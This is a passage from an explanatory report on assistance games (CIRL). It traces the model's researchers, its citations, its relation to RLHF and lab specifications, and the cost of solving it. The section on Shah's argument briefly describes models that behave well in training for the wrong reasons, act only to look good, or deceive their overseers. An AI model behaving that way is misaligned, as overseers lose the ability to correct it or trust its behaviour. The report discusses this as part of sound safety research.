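| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CIRL and several of its first extensions | Facebook for a year, then MIT | Still presenting the model in 2021 as a tool for analysing alignment |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Faster ways of solving the game; pedagogic and pragmatic behaviour | Waymo, then Princeton | Still developing the model in 2026 |
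| Rohin Shah | The comparison of assistance with reward learning | Google DeepMind | Technical AI safety |
| Michael Dennis | Co-author of the same comparison | Google DeepMind | Automatic design of training environments |
| Smitha Milli | When robots should obey; errors in the human model | Meta | Effects of ranking algorithms on their users |
| Lawrence Chan | People who are still learning what they like | Redwood Research, then METR | Evaluation of language models |
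| Vael Gates | Pedagogic and pragmatic behaviour | Stanford, then FAR AI | Community building in AI safety |

Three of the seven went to AI companies and stayed there, and two went to AI safety non-profits. Only Fernández Fisac co-wrote any of the 2025 and 2026 papers on the model discussed below. Most of these students entered AI safety or research on people and machines through assistance games, then moved on to other problems.

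Working on the model was good for an academic career. As far as CHAI knew in 2020, Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university after giving a job talk about misaligned AI and CHAI's new model. In June 2021, shortly before he started at MIT, Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021) about CIRL and two of the papers that grew out of it. Five years after the first paper, this work was still central to his reputation.

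Fernández Fisac's career is the clearest case of the idea passing from teacher to student and then to a new university. He became interested in CHAI's work when he took the 2016 course, and then attended CHAI's seminar regularly. He co-wrote a 2018 paper on solving CIRL games more efficiently and was the first author of another on pedagogic and pragmatic behaviour. At Princeton he has continued this line of research with Elle Lazarski, who works in his department, and their 2026 paper builds directly on his Berkeley work.

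Other graduates took related ideas into university robotics. Dorsa Sadigh, who finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017, became a professor at Stanford. CHAI judged 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 to be directly related to its research goals, compared with 12 of Fernández Fisac's 21. Those goals were broad, and CHAI described many of her papers as work on inferring what people want in settings that only resemble assistance games. Her student Erdem Bıyık did a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Andrea Bajcsy, who had worked on what a robot should do when a person's goal is not among the possibilities in its model, went to Carnegie Mellon.

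The graduates who stayed closest to assistance games mostly work on robotics, which suits the model well. A household robot shares a room with one person, can watch what that person does, and has to act before it is certain of the goal. At least one postdoc, Justin Svegliato, also continued the work at Berkeley. He joined CHAI to work with Russell and co-wrote *AssistanceZero* in 2025.

### The history of one extension

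*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* is an example of CIRL research that came out of CHAI's internships. Lawrence Chan arrived as an undergraduate intern in June 2017, and Hadfield-Menell suggested that he work on CIRL's assumption that people already know what they want. Chan wrote a first version of a new model in less than a week. He called it cooperative reinforcement learning because the human and the robot worked together on a reinforcement learning problem.

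Finding the robot's best policy took much longer. In CIRL, the robot only needs a belief about θ. In Chan's version, the human has beliefs too, based on what they have tried so far, so the robot also needs a probability for each set of beliefs the human might hold. The standard POMDP solvers of the time tracked these probabilities explicitly and scaled poorly with the size of the hidden state.

Chan instead simulated the human and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory to play the robot. This required no explicit representation of beliefs, since the network could learn to retain whatever information improved its score. By the end of August 2017, the method worked on a row of slot machines with five simple kinds of simulated human. He later ran a conventional solver for hours and confirmed that the network had found the best policy in some cases.

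Chan wrote much of the paper in the last few days before the deadline for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which rejected it in April 2018. The reviewers thought that the framework was very general but that most of the experiments were on slot machines. They wanted theorems or a clear lesson, and many wrongly believed that the neural network was playing the part of the human.

Chan returned to the project in August 2018, by then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He and his co-authors dropped the general framework, restricted the paper to slot machines, added some theory and changed the title. They missed the deadline for another machine learning conference and published the paper in 2019 at HRI, a smaller conference on human–robot interaction, 19 months after the internship began. The paper doesn't mention CIRL, even though CIRL had inspired it. Chan now thinks leaving it out was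 an overreaction to the reviews.

In 2026, Chan judged that essentially nobody in AI safety had built on the paper. He thinks this is mainly because models in the style of assistance games never became popular. They were too hard to apply to large neural networks, and in his view they didn't lead to many useful ideas. By 2022, RLHF had become the default. Chan also thinks that restricting the paper to slot machines removed much of what had made the idea interesting, and that even a small experiment on real people would have strengthened it. He thinks the paper mostly affected his own career, by helping him get into graduate school and teaching him how to do research.

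CHAI had presented the same paper differently in 2020, when Russell listed it as one of three papers in the main CIRL line and credited that line with efficient methods for helping people who are unsure of their own preferences. Both descriptions can be true, since a paper can solve a real problem in a research programme that few outsiders follow. How one student paper fared is also weak evidence about a whole field, especially when its first author can point to faults in the paper itself. Chan's broader judgement deserves more weight, because he knew the model well, had worked with its inventors and still chose to work on something else.

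### Citing, extending and using

Citations are an unreliable measure of influence. A count of CIRL's citations would miss the bandit paper, which extends CIRL without referring to it, and would include any paper that mentions CIRL once in a list of earlier work.

Russell reported that, as of September 2020, Hadfield-Menell's 33 publications had 519 citations in total, so the CIRL paper had at most that many in its first four years. Semantic Scholar, the search engine CHAI links to for these records, labels a citation "highly influential" when the earlier work seems to have mattered a good deal to the new paper. Of the 519 citations, 27 had that label, or about 5%. The proportion was between 5% and 7% for Fernández Fisac, Sadigh and Shah as well. These figures cover everything the four had published, so they don't show how often researchers used CIRL in particular. They suggest that, even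 for successful researchers in this area, most citing papers drew fairly lightly on the work they cited.

Recent papers cite CIRL for very different purposes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses complexity theory to study how hard alignment is. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about machines that teach people skills, and it also cites *AssistanceZero*.

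Others engage with the idea itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a theory of AI systems that act on a person's behalf without waiting for instructions. It takes from assistance games the principle that such a system should stay uncertain about what the person wants and leave the person able to correct or stop it. It adds that the system should also be uncertain about the person's condition and how they understand the situation. Assistance games influenced the paper's ideas, but its theory is expressed in words.

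*The Specification Trap* (2025) cites the model critically, arguing that assistance games derive how a machine ought to behave from facts about how people do behave. It also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for trading one against another. If he was right, a person may have no true reward function, but an assistance game assumes that one exists and that the machine is uncertain what it is.

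This objection is more fundamental than the problem Chan worked on, since the people in his model can at least discover their preferences. On Berlin's view, some choices might have no correct answer. The objection matters most for large questions, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. It matters much less when a user wants an assistant to delete a particular folder, because the assistant only has to find out which folder the user means.

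Far fewer papers extend the model than cite it, and most of those that do come from researchers with ties to Berkeley. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 develop the mathematics or present new ways to solve the game. Russell co-wrote three of them (Laidlaw et al., Emmons et al., and Ananthakrishnan et al.), and a fourth comes from Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton.

The fifth paper is the only one with no current Berkeley researcher or CHAI graduate among its authors. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) list affiliations in Singapore and Oxford. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adapts the assistance game to conversation. The hidden goal is a description in ordinary language, the assistant can ask questions as one of its actions, and each question places a burden on the user. One of the four authors, Tan Zhi-Xuan, had already published on assistance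 games in 2024, so this looks like a continuing line of work outside Berkeley. Five papers are too few for a reliable proportion, and a full search would surely find others.

Five of the six earlier papers that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite in their summary of work on the AI assistance problem have authors from the Berkeley group. The sixth is the 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, which came before CIRL. This may be because Berkeley authors know their colleagues' work best. The group has widened within the university. The 2016 authors worked mainly on AI and robotics, whereas the 2026 authors include Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab, who are known for machine learning theory. Haghtalab had become a CHAI affiliate by the end of 2021.

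The Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety research, has a short entry on the area called *Assistance games, assistive agents*. It lists only five outputs, four of which have Russell or Dragan as an author. One of the five, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, fits the area only loosely, because it drops the inference at the centre of the 2016 model. Dragan, who helped invent that model, co-wrote the paper.

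The five papers that extend the game consist of theory and tests in research settings, such as building with blocks or answering ambiguous questions from a simulated user. None of them covers a product in use. They are evidence that researchers still study the model, but they provide no evidence about whether any company trains its systems this way.

CHAI made modest claims about CIRL's influence. In 2020 Russell wrote that the work had made it easier for many researchers to discuss "the alignment problem" between one person and one AI system in technical detail. This fits the citations, since several of the papers above use assistance games mainly to state the problem clearly. Russell did not claim that industry had adopted the model. He thought most AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard approach without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice.

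CHAI planned to provide that evidence, perhaps with the help of companies, by building better versions of systems people already used. The possibilities included recommender systems, personal robots and personal digital assistants. OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT, a digital assistant trained using human ratings, which it released in November 2022. Russell called the release a turning point and saw it as an opportunity for CHAI to give more attention to regulation. In April 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues showed in *AssistanceZero* that it was possible to solve a complex assistance game. Their assistant helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

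## What frontier labs did instead, and what they took up

The labs' main training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed at the same time as assistance games. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind compared their own work with the CIRL paper and explained which of its ideas they shared. But OpenAI's 2022 paper on training a commercial language model with this method did not cite CIRL.

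### From video clips to instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train programs on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a reward function. A program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the program learned to earn high scores from that model.

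On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. The Atari results were more mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

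Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as a special case of CIRL in which the human's only move is to state a preference, but they didn't present it as a development of CIRL. They credited the basic approach to Riad Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 papers, and their way of collecting feedback to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Fern was also the first author of the 2014 model of assistance that preceded CIRL, so the two lines of research had people in common before either had its current name.

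The 2017 system had a crude version of a belief about the goal. It trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, since a pair with matching predictions would probably teach it little. It also had a simple human model, in which people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a vastly better clip would win only 95% of its comparisons.

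An assistant solving an assistance game would value a question by how much the answer would improve its later actions. Christiano and colleagues agreed that this was the better principle but left it for future work. The method they used instead to choose which clips people compared led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing clips at random.

They also had little financial reason to refine it. Computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25, and 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the need for human feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. In an assistance game, the machine learns a lot from a few well-chosen interactions, but this is one advantage that matters less when each answer costs under a cent.

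*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this approach into a research agenda at DeepMind. A reward model would learn what the user wanted, and reinforcement learning would work out how to achieve it. The 2020 comparison of assistance with reward learning later criticised this separation because it prevents a machine from planning for what it will learn later. DeepMind's researchers liked the separation because they could check the reward model independently of the program it trained, and plug in a more capable learning program whenever one became available. They also wanted aligned systems to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned ones.

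The agenda has a section on CIRL, which it describes as a formal model of reward modelling as a two-player game. Leike and colleagues made two criticisms:

- **The prior.** CIRL replaces the problem of writing a reward function with the problem of writing a probability distribution over reward functions, and the results depend on how good that distribution is.
- **The user.** An optimal solution prescribes how the human should behave, and nobody can make users follow such a prescription. It also assumes that people can see their own reward function. If they could, they might as well give it to the machine directly.

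The criticism of the prior is fair, but reward modelling has a similar problem. A reward model has to score situations that no user has rated, and its scores there depend on how the network happens to generalise. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the problem might need new kinds of network. In practice, a neural network already has some way of generalising, whereas somebody has to write down a prior. CIRL's inventors had already conceded the point about the user, and a lot of later work avoids the problem by assuming a fixed model of the human.

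Leike and colleagues also wrote that two insights from CIRL motivated their work. The first was that a machine can pursue a reward it cannot observe, which helps when people cannot rate every step it takes. The second was that a central difficulty in alignment is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want. They hoped reward models would eventually provide uncertainty estimates, so that an agent could defer to a person when the uncertainty was large, much as an optimal assistant does. But they judged that deep learning in 2018 could not produce good enough estimates in unfamiliar situations.

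*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a commercial language model that could continue a piece of text but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3, so a company could see the method's value without a theory of alignment.

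InstructGPT's contractors inferred what each user wanted from the prompt when they wrote or ranked answers. They usually could not see the prompt's context, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Unlike the human in an assistance game, the user had no chance to correct the inference.

InstructGPT also complicates the claim by Laidlaw and colleagues that training for highly rated single responses discourages hedging. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among the model's faults. The behavior RLHF encourages depends heavily on what the raters like and what they are instructed to reward.

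The InstructGPT paper cites neither CIRL nor Russell, but it cites the 2018 DeepMind agenda as a source for the aim of training models to act on the user's intention. The documented link from CIRL to InstructGPT is therefore indirect, through that agenda, and limited to this general aim.

The path from the 2017 experiment is much shorter because it involved the same people. Jan Leike worked on all three papers, first at DeepMind and then as one of the leaders of the OpenAI team. Christiano worked on the first and the last. OpenAI didn't have to be persuaded to adopt an outside theory, since the people who had developed the method already worked there.

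### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained with human preferences, feedback on their reasoning and verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards are based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are then 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it.

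OpenAI said it trained its 2024 model o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that behaviors such as checking an answer had emerged in its R1 model through reinforcement learning, even in a version that had not first been trained on worked examples.

When a problem has a checkable answer, the machine has no uncertainty to resolve about the goal. This makes verifiable rewards convenient, but it also moves training away from the assistance game. The machine is again pursuing an objective set in advance, which Russell had warned against.

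*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, describes a recent shift towards agentic training, in which the model earns reward for searching, planning and using tools over many steps. An assistance game needs long interactions like these, which most early RLHF lacked, but it also needs a user with a hidden goal, and a long task need not include one. For example, a model can spend hours repairing a program against a fixed set of tests without having to find out what a user wants.

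The labs say little about how they combine these methods. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that different behaviours, such as following instructions, keeping to safety limits and expressing uncertainty, often need different techniques. It names one technique, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI describes the Model Spec, its public framework for how its models should behave, as an interface and not an implementation, so the document is good evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models but weak evidence of how it trains them.

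### What the labs ask of their models

Documents from three labs bear on uncertainty about goals and on asking before acting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives detailed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The table grades the evidence in these documents on the scale introduced at the start.

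| Source | What the lab wants | How it seeks it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Questions when an action depends on a guess about the user's intent; obedience to a ranked set of instructions | Written rules | Same behaviour by another method |
| Shah and colleagues | Questions about preferences, approval for consequential actions, acceptance of correction | Choice of training data and rewards | Same behaviour by another method |
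| Anthropic | Helpfulness, honesty and good values | A written description of character | None, since almost any assistant could have these aims |

OpenAI comes closest to the logic of an assistance game in its advice on misunderstandings. Because an assistant may misread an instruction or be misled by a malicious website, OpenAI wants it to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". The optimal assistant in an assistance game would follow nearly the same rule, but OpenAI gives no probabilities and no scale for weighing a mistake against an interruption. It leaves that judgement to the model, whose training determines how well it judges.

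OpenAI also recognises that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, but it responds mainly by writing more specific guidance, which makes the model's behaviour more predictable without that information. For tasks with side effects, OpenAI asks the model to favour reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, while balancing this against getting the job done quickly.

### Deference by written rule

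In an assistance game, the machine defers because it is unsure of the goal and treats the human's actions as evidence about it. OpenAI's models are meant to defer because of a chain of command. Each instruction has a level of authority that depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or the user, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI says that its own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

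Suppose a user asks for help making a bomb. In the basic assistance game, the request is evidence that the user wants a bomb, and the machine shares the user's reward, so it should help unless it thinks the user will regret it. Other people's interests count only if the user cares about them. Under the chain of command, a safety rule outranks the user, so the model should refuse. If the user instead asks the model to insult them for fun, the request outranks a default rule against abuse, so the model should generally comply.

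A lab has to deal with developers, users and everyone else its products affect, while the two-player game includes only one person. Researchers can extend the game to several people, but then they have to decide how to weigh one person's reward against another's. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 and thought it was impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once. A ranked list of authorities is a rough answer, but a company can write it down and defend it.

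People can also debate written rules publicly in a way that they cannot debate a learned reward. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the decisions, and people would have no way to debate, for example, which content it should refuse to produce. This is a serious objection to relying on a machine's inferences about human values, however good they are. But no list of rules can anticipate every case. OpenAI accepts this and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty and keeping track of what the user wants over time.

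Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. It wants Claude to have good values and also be good at its job, as a person can. The machine in an assistance game has no values except the human's. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's constitution also includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. These constraints hold whatever the model concludes about the user's goals.

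### Google DeepMind's use of the idea

Shah and colleagues cite both CIRL and the 2020 comparison of assistance with reward learning when they discuss corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction and keep people informed and in control. They note that researchers have proposed getting some of the benefits of corrigibility from agents that are uncertain about their goal and learn it from human behaviour.

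They also think a lab can instead pursue the same end by training for corrigibility entirely through its choice of data and rewards, without changing the learning algorithm. For example, it could reward a model for volunteering information the user would want. They also suggest that an agent clarify the user's preferences when necessary, explain its plans, and ask for approval before a consequential step such as an expensive purchase.

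In the 2020 paper, a question is useful because the assistant learns what to do. Shah and colleagues' main safety argument for these habits is instead that questions and explanations let the user watch the agent and might help the user catch it misbehaving. They expect a trade-off as agents improve. Today's agents have to check in often because they are unreliable, but people may prefer better ones to work alone, and a lab might then have to keep the agent asking for safety's sake.

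Elsewhere, the plan makes heavy use of uncertainty, but mostly in systems that oversee the model. An uncertain judge can pass a suspicious action on to a more expensive judge or a person, and researchers can use uncertainty to choose the most useful new training examples. Shah and colleagues report that the standard mathematical methods for tracking uncertainty are often hard to apply to large language models. Researchers often rely instead on the model to reason about its uncertainty in words, but current models report it inconsistently.

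The plan treats the arrival of very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it favours methods that Google DeepMind could add to its existing training quickly. That requirement counts heavily against the full assistance game, which would need a new training set-up and practical ways to solve the game. Rewarding a model for asking a sensible question needs neither, so the plan adopts the behaviour of a good assistant without the game that was supposed to produce it.

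### The people who moved

Google DeepMind almost certainly knew about the game it left out, because two leaders of its safety work had helped to develop it. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the CIRL paper, is director of AI safety and alignment there and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to her profile by the non-profit FAR.AI. Shah, first author of the 2020 comparison, leads the AGI safety and alignment team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks.

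Both signed the 2025 plan, as did Scott Emmons, first author of the paper on observation interference in assistance games. The plan also cites research by Michael Dennis (another CHAI graduate at Google DeepMind) and others on training agents to do well in whichever possible world would most expose their mistakes. This is related to uncertainty about goals, but here the agent is uncertain about the world it will face.

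In July 2025 Dragan gave an invited lecture at ICML, *What to optimize for*, on what she had brought from robotics to frontier AI. Its abstract describes a career that ran from the motion of robot arms through virtual assistants and self-driving cars to Google's Gemini models. All of this work involved improving some score, but she had come to think that choosing the right score was a deeper and harder question than how to improve it. She also thought her experience with this question was now useful in making Gemini a safe collaborator.

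The abstract does not mention assistance games. Dragan says the concern behind CIRL carried over, namely that people are bad at stating what they want and machines should not take a stated goal at face value. This is evidence that the research shaped how a senior person at a frontier lab thinks, but it doesn't show that Gemini's training uses any part of the CIRL model.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without these people. A company whose agents can delete files and spend money has commercial reasons to make them ask first, and OpenAI wants similar behaviour from its models. Dragan and Shah may have given this behaviour more weight at Google DeepMind. But the plan covers it in a few paragraphs among many other proposals, and focuses mostly on oversight, robust training and monitoring.

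### Shah's argument about learned programs

Shah thinks assistance games are a very good framework, but he does not work on them. They address what an AI system should do. He considers it more pressing to work out how to get a system to do that, and he spends most of his time on this problem.

His argument starts from the way deep learning produces a capable system:

1. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples.
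2. The capable thing is the program that the search finds. The search procedure itself knows nothing about what people want.
3. For the system to be safe in the way an assistance game promises, the learned program itself must stay uncertain about people's goals and learn from their behaviour.
4. Training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs behave identically there, and only some of them reason about uncertain goals.

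A lab might train an assistant on thousands of ambiguous requests to delete files and reward it for asking which folder the user means. Training could produce a program that tracks what the user might want and asks when the doubt matters. It could equally produce one that asks a question whenever a request contains the word "delete". Both would score perfectly on these requests, but if a user later asked the assistant to overwrite a backup, the second program, unlike the first, would go ahead without asking which one.

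Shah says he would be much more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, because engineers could then write the uncertainty about goals into the part of the system that makes decisions. In 2016 it was natural to expect AI to develop that way. Shah also doubts that good techniques for handling explicit probabilities over very complicated rewards will arrive in time.

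The premise is well supported. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for why its models sometimes depart from the Model Spec, saying that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. In Chan's early, small-scale experiment, a neural network matched the best policy for simple slot machines in the cases he could check, so deep learning can solve small assistance games. But we cannot tell from the network's correct choices whether it had anything like a belief about the person it was helping, or how it would treat a kind of person absent from its training.

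The argument also applies to RLHF, because training a model to produce answers that people like leaves open whether the learned program is trying to help them or only to look good. Google DeepMind's approach to corrigibility has the same weakness. Shah and colleagues hope that a model trained to accept correction will keep accepting it in new situations, but they recognise that a deceptive model could behave just as well during training. Every method of judging a network by its behaviour has this problem. Shah's choice of work is consistent with this, since oversight, robust training and the study of models' internal workings are all attempts to deal with the problem.

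The argument does weaken the guarantee that assistance games seemed to offer, because proofs about an optimal assistant do not cover a network that has only acted like one so far. This may not matter much to a lab that only wants a more useful assistant, since it can find most failures by testing and then retrain the model. It matters far more if a single failure could be catastrophic.

The choice of reward still matters if the argument is right. A lab has to reward something, and rewarding the result of a whole interaction could produce better behaviour than rewarding a single pleasing answer, even if neither determines what goes on inside the network. Shah accepts that deep learning can solve assistance games and has worked on doing so. He has objected when others cited him as saying the model is irrelevant to modern deep learning. Alex Turner, another contributor to the 2025 plan, does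 hold that view, with moderate confidence.

The argument only partly explains what the labs did. It shows why someone who knew the model well would join a lab and work on other things, but the papers of 2017 to 2022 do not rely on it. They cite cheap human feedback, the difficulty of specifying a prior, users who will not play their part optimally and, above all, good results.

### Did RLHF come from Berkeley?

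Shah has also defended CHAI's record. Russell wanted AI researchers to stop writing fixed reward functions and hoping they would work. Shah argues that the field made that change with RLHF, and that CHAI did a lot of the early work on it. He thinks this reflects well on Russell.

The claim about fixed reward functions is about half right. OpenAI did not specify InstructGPT's objective by hand, but the model was still trained only to raise a score. Ouyang and colleagues could have kept collecting comparisons as the model improved, but most of their comparisons came from versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In CHAI's terms, RLHF changed where the objective comes from, but the machine still treats it as fully known. With verifiable rewards, programmers have since gone back to specifying objectives directly, at least for mathematics and code.

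The claim about early work is harder to assess, because Shah gave no examples. The references in the labs' papers offer limited support. Christiano and colleagues cited CIRL as a broader framework that could include their method, but took the method itself from elsewhere. Berkeley's clearest technical contribution to the 2017 experiments was trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm for improving a policy in small, safe steps, which Christiano and colleagues used to train their simulated robots. Its inventors include Pieter Abbeel, who also helped invent CIRL, and Michael Jordan, who worked on the 2026 paper about learning in assistance games. InstructGPT used a simpler successor to the algorithm. Berkeley therefore helped the labs optimise a learned reward, the half of the problem that Russell thought already had too much of the field's attention.

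References can miss influence that passed through conversations, seminars and shared colleagues. They also miss ideas so widely accepted that nobody thinks to cite them, and the idea that machines should learn what people want may have become one of those by 2022. Even so, Shah claims little influence for CIRL itself. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, he noted that the leading chatbots had turned out to be very much like assistants, which he counted as a successful prediction. But he thought it unlikely that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to cause this, and that made the research look less useful to him in hindsight.

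## What it takes to solve the game

Assistance games pose two problems that RLHF mostly avoids. The machine has to plan while it is unsure of the goal and while a second player reacts to what it does, which takes a lot of computation. It also needs a realistic model of human behavior, or what it learns in training will not work with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because of these problems. Both have become easier to handle since 2016, which raises the question of how much of the labs' neglect they explain.

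### Why a second player makes planning harder

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. An ordinary Markov decision process, in which the planner sees the whole state, is easy by this standard because the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A POMDP is much harder, and the known exact methods for planning a limited number of steps ahead take exponential time in the worst case.

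Adding a second player makes the problem harder still. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents work for one shared reward, but each must act on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that this problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve them all in polynomial time, and the best one probably needs doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, exponential growth might mean 2^5, or 32, steps, while doubly exponential growth would mean 2^32, or more than four billion.

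The proof turns a huge tiling puzzle into a short game. The puzzle is to tile a grid with about a million squares on each side, following rules about which types of tile may sit next to each other. In the game, chance picks two squares and reveals one to each player. Each player then names a tile for their own square without knowing where the other's is, and they lose a point if the two tiles break a rule. The game takes only about 80 steps, because chance reveals the positions one binary digit at a time. But the players can be sure of never losing a point only if both use the same valid tiling of all trillion squares. A single player who saw both squares could pick two tiles that fit. The game is hard because neither player knows what the other has seen, so they have no common belief to plan from.

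An assistance game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP because the human's only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for one planner, a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose state combines the visible state with θ. With 1,000 visible states and six possible values of θ, this POMDP has only 6,000 states.

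Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this kind of translation as exact because it preserves the value of every plan. He also points out two limits of such translations. First, a translation that works for planning may be no use for learning, because a planner needs to know the rules of the situation in advance. Second, when several joint plans are equally good, planning for both players at once gives the best possible score but doesn't determine which plan two separate players should follow. This is a problem with a real user, who has had no chance to agree on a plan with the coordinator.

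The translation also moves some of the difficulty into the number of options the coordinator has to consider. Suppose the human has three possible actions and there are six possible goals. A rule for the human assigns an action to each goal, so the coordinator can choose among 3^6, or 729, rules. If the robot has three actions too, there are 2,187 options in every round. With 20 goals, there would be about 3.5 billion rules for the human alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the translated game "may still be very challenging."

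### Planning without the list of rules

Two years later, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the list. Three of the four inventors of CIRL were co-authors. The method relies on the human in the game knowing everything. Exact planning works backwards from the last round, so when it reaches an earlier round, it has already worked out how the robot would respond to each possible human action. It can therefore calculate the human's best action for each θ directly and ignore all the other rules. This cuts the work in each planning step by a factor equal to the number of rules.

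Malik and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients for a dish that only the human knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times less. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients increased the solving time more than adding recipes did, because it gave both players more actions. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours. They also solved a game with about ten billion states by combining the idea with approximate planning.

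Malik and colleagues' method also relaxed the unrealistic assumption that the human never makes a mistake, which earlier exact solutions needed in order to be optimal. It still requires a known rule linking the human's choices to the value of each action, such as one in which the human is more likely to choose better actions.

In the best solutions, the simulated human taught the robot in ways that few people would think of. In one game, the dish was either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot began with meat, which both dishes need. A human who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, while one who wanted a sandwich did nothing, because soup also contains bread and preparing it would have been a less clear signal. Pairs that followed such plans always made the right dish, whereas plain IRL got it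 wrong up to half the time.

A person might well just start on the bread without trying to teach the robot which dish they want. In a version with four recipes, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught. This fell to about 70% when the human acted efficiently without teaching, and to about 40% when a human who did not teach also made mistakes. Faster planning does not help much if the person behaves differently from the human the robot planned for. A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues gave some sign that people do teach robots, but they called this evidence very preliminary.

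### The cost of a wrong human model

Programs that learn chess or Go can improve by playing against themselves. In a two-player competitive game, the best policy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. In a cooperative game there is no such guarantee, because a partner who does something unexpected can ruin a plan that depends on them.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) describes experiments with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players have to coordinate in a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked very well together, but when they were paired with a program that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that program. A study with real people found the same pattern, but weaker. The better agents' advantage came mainly from adapting to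 what their partner was doing.

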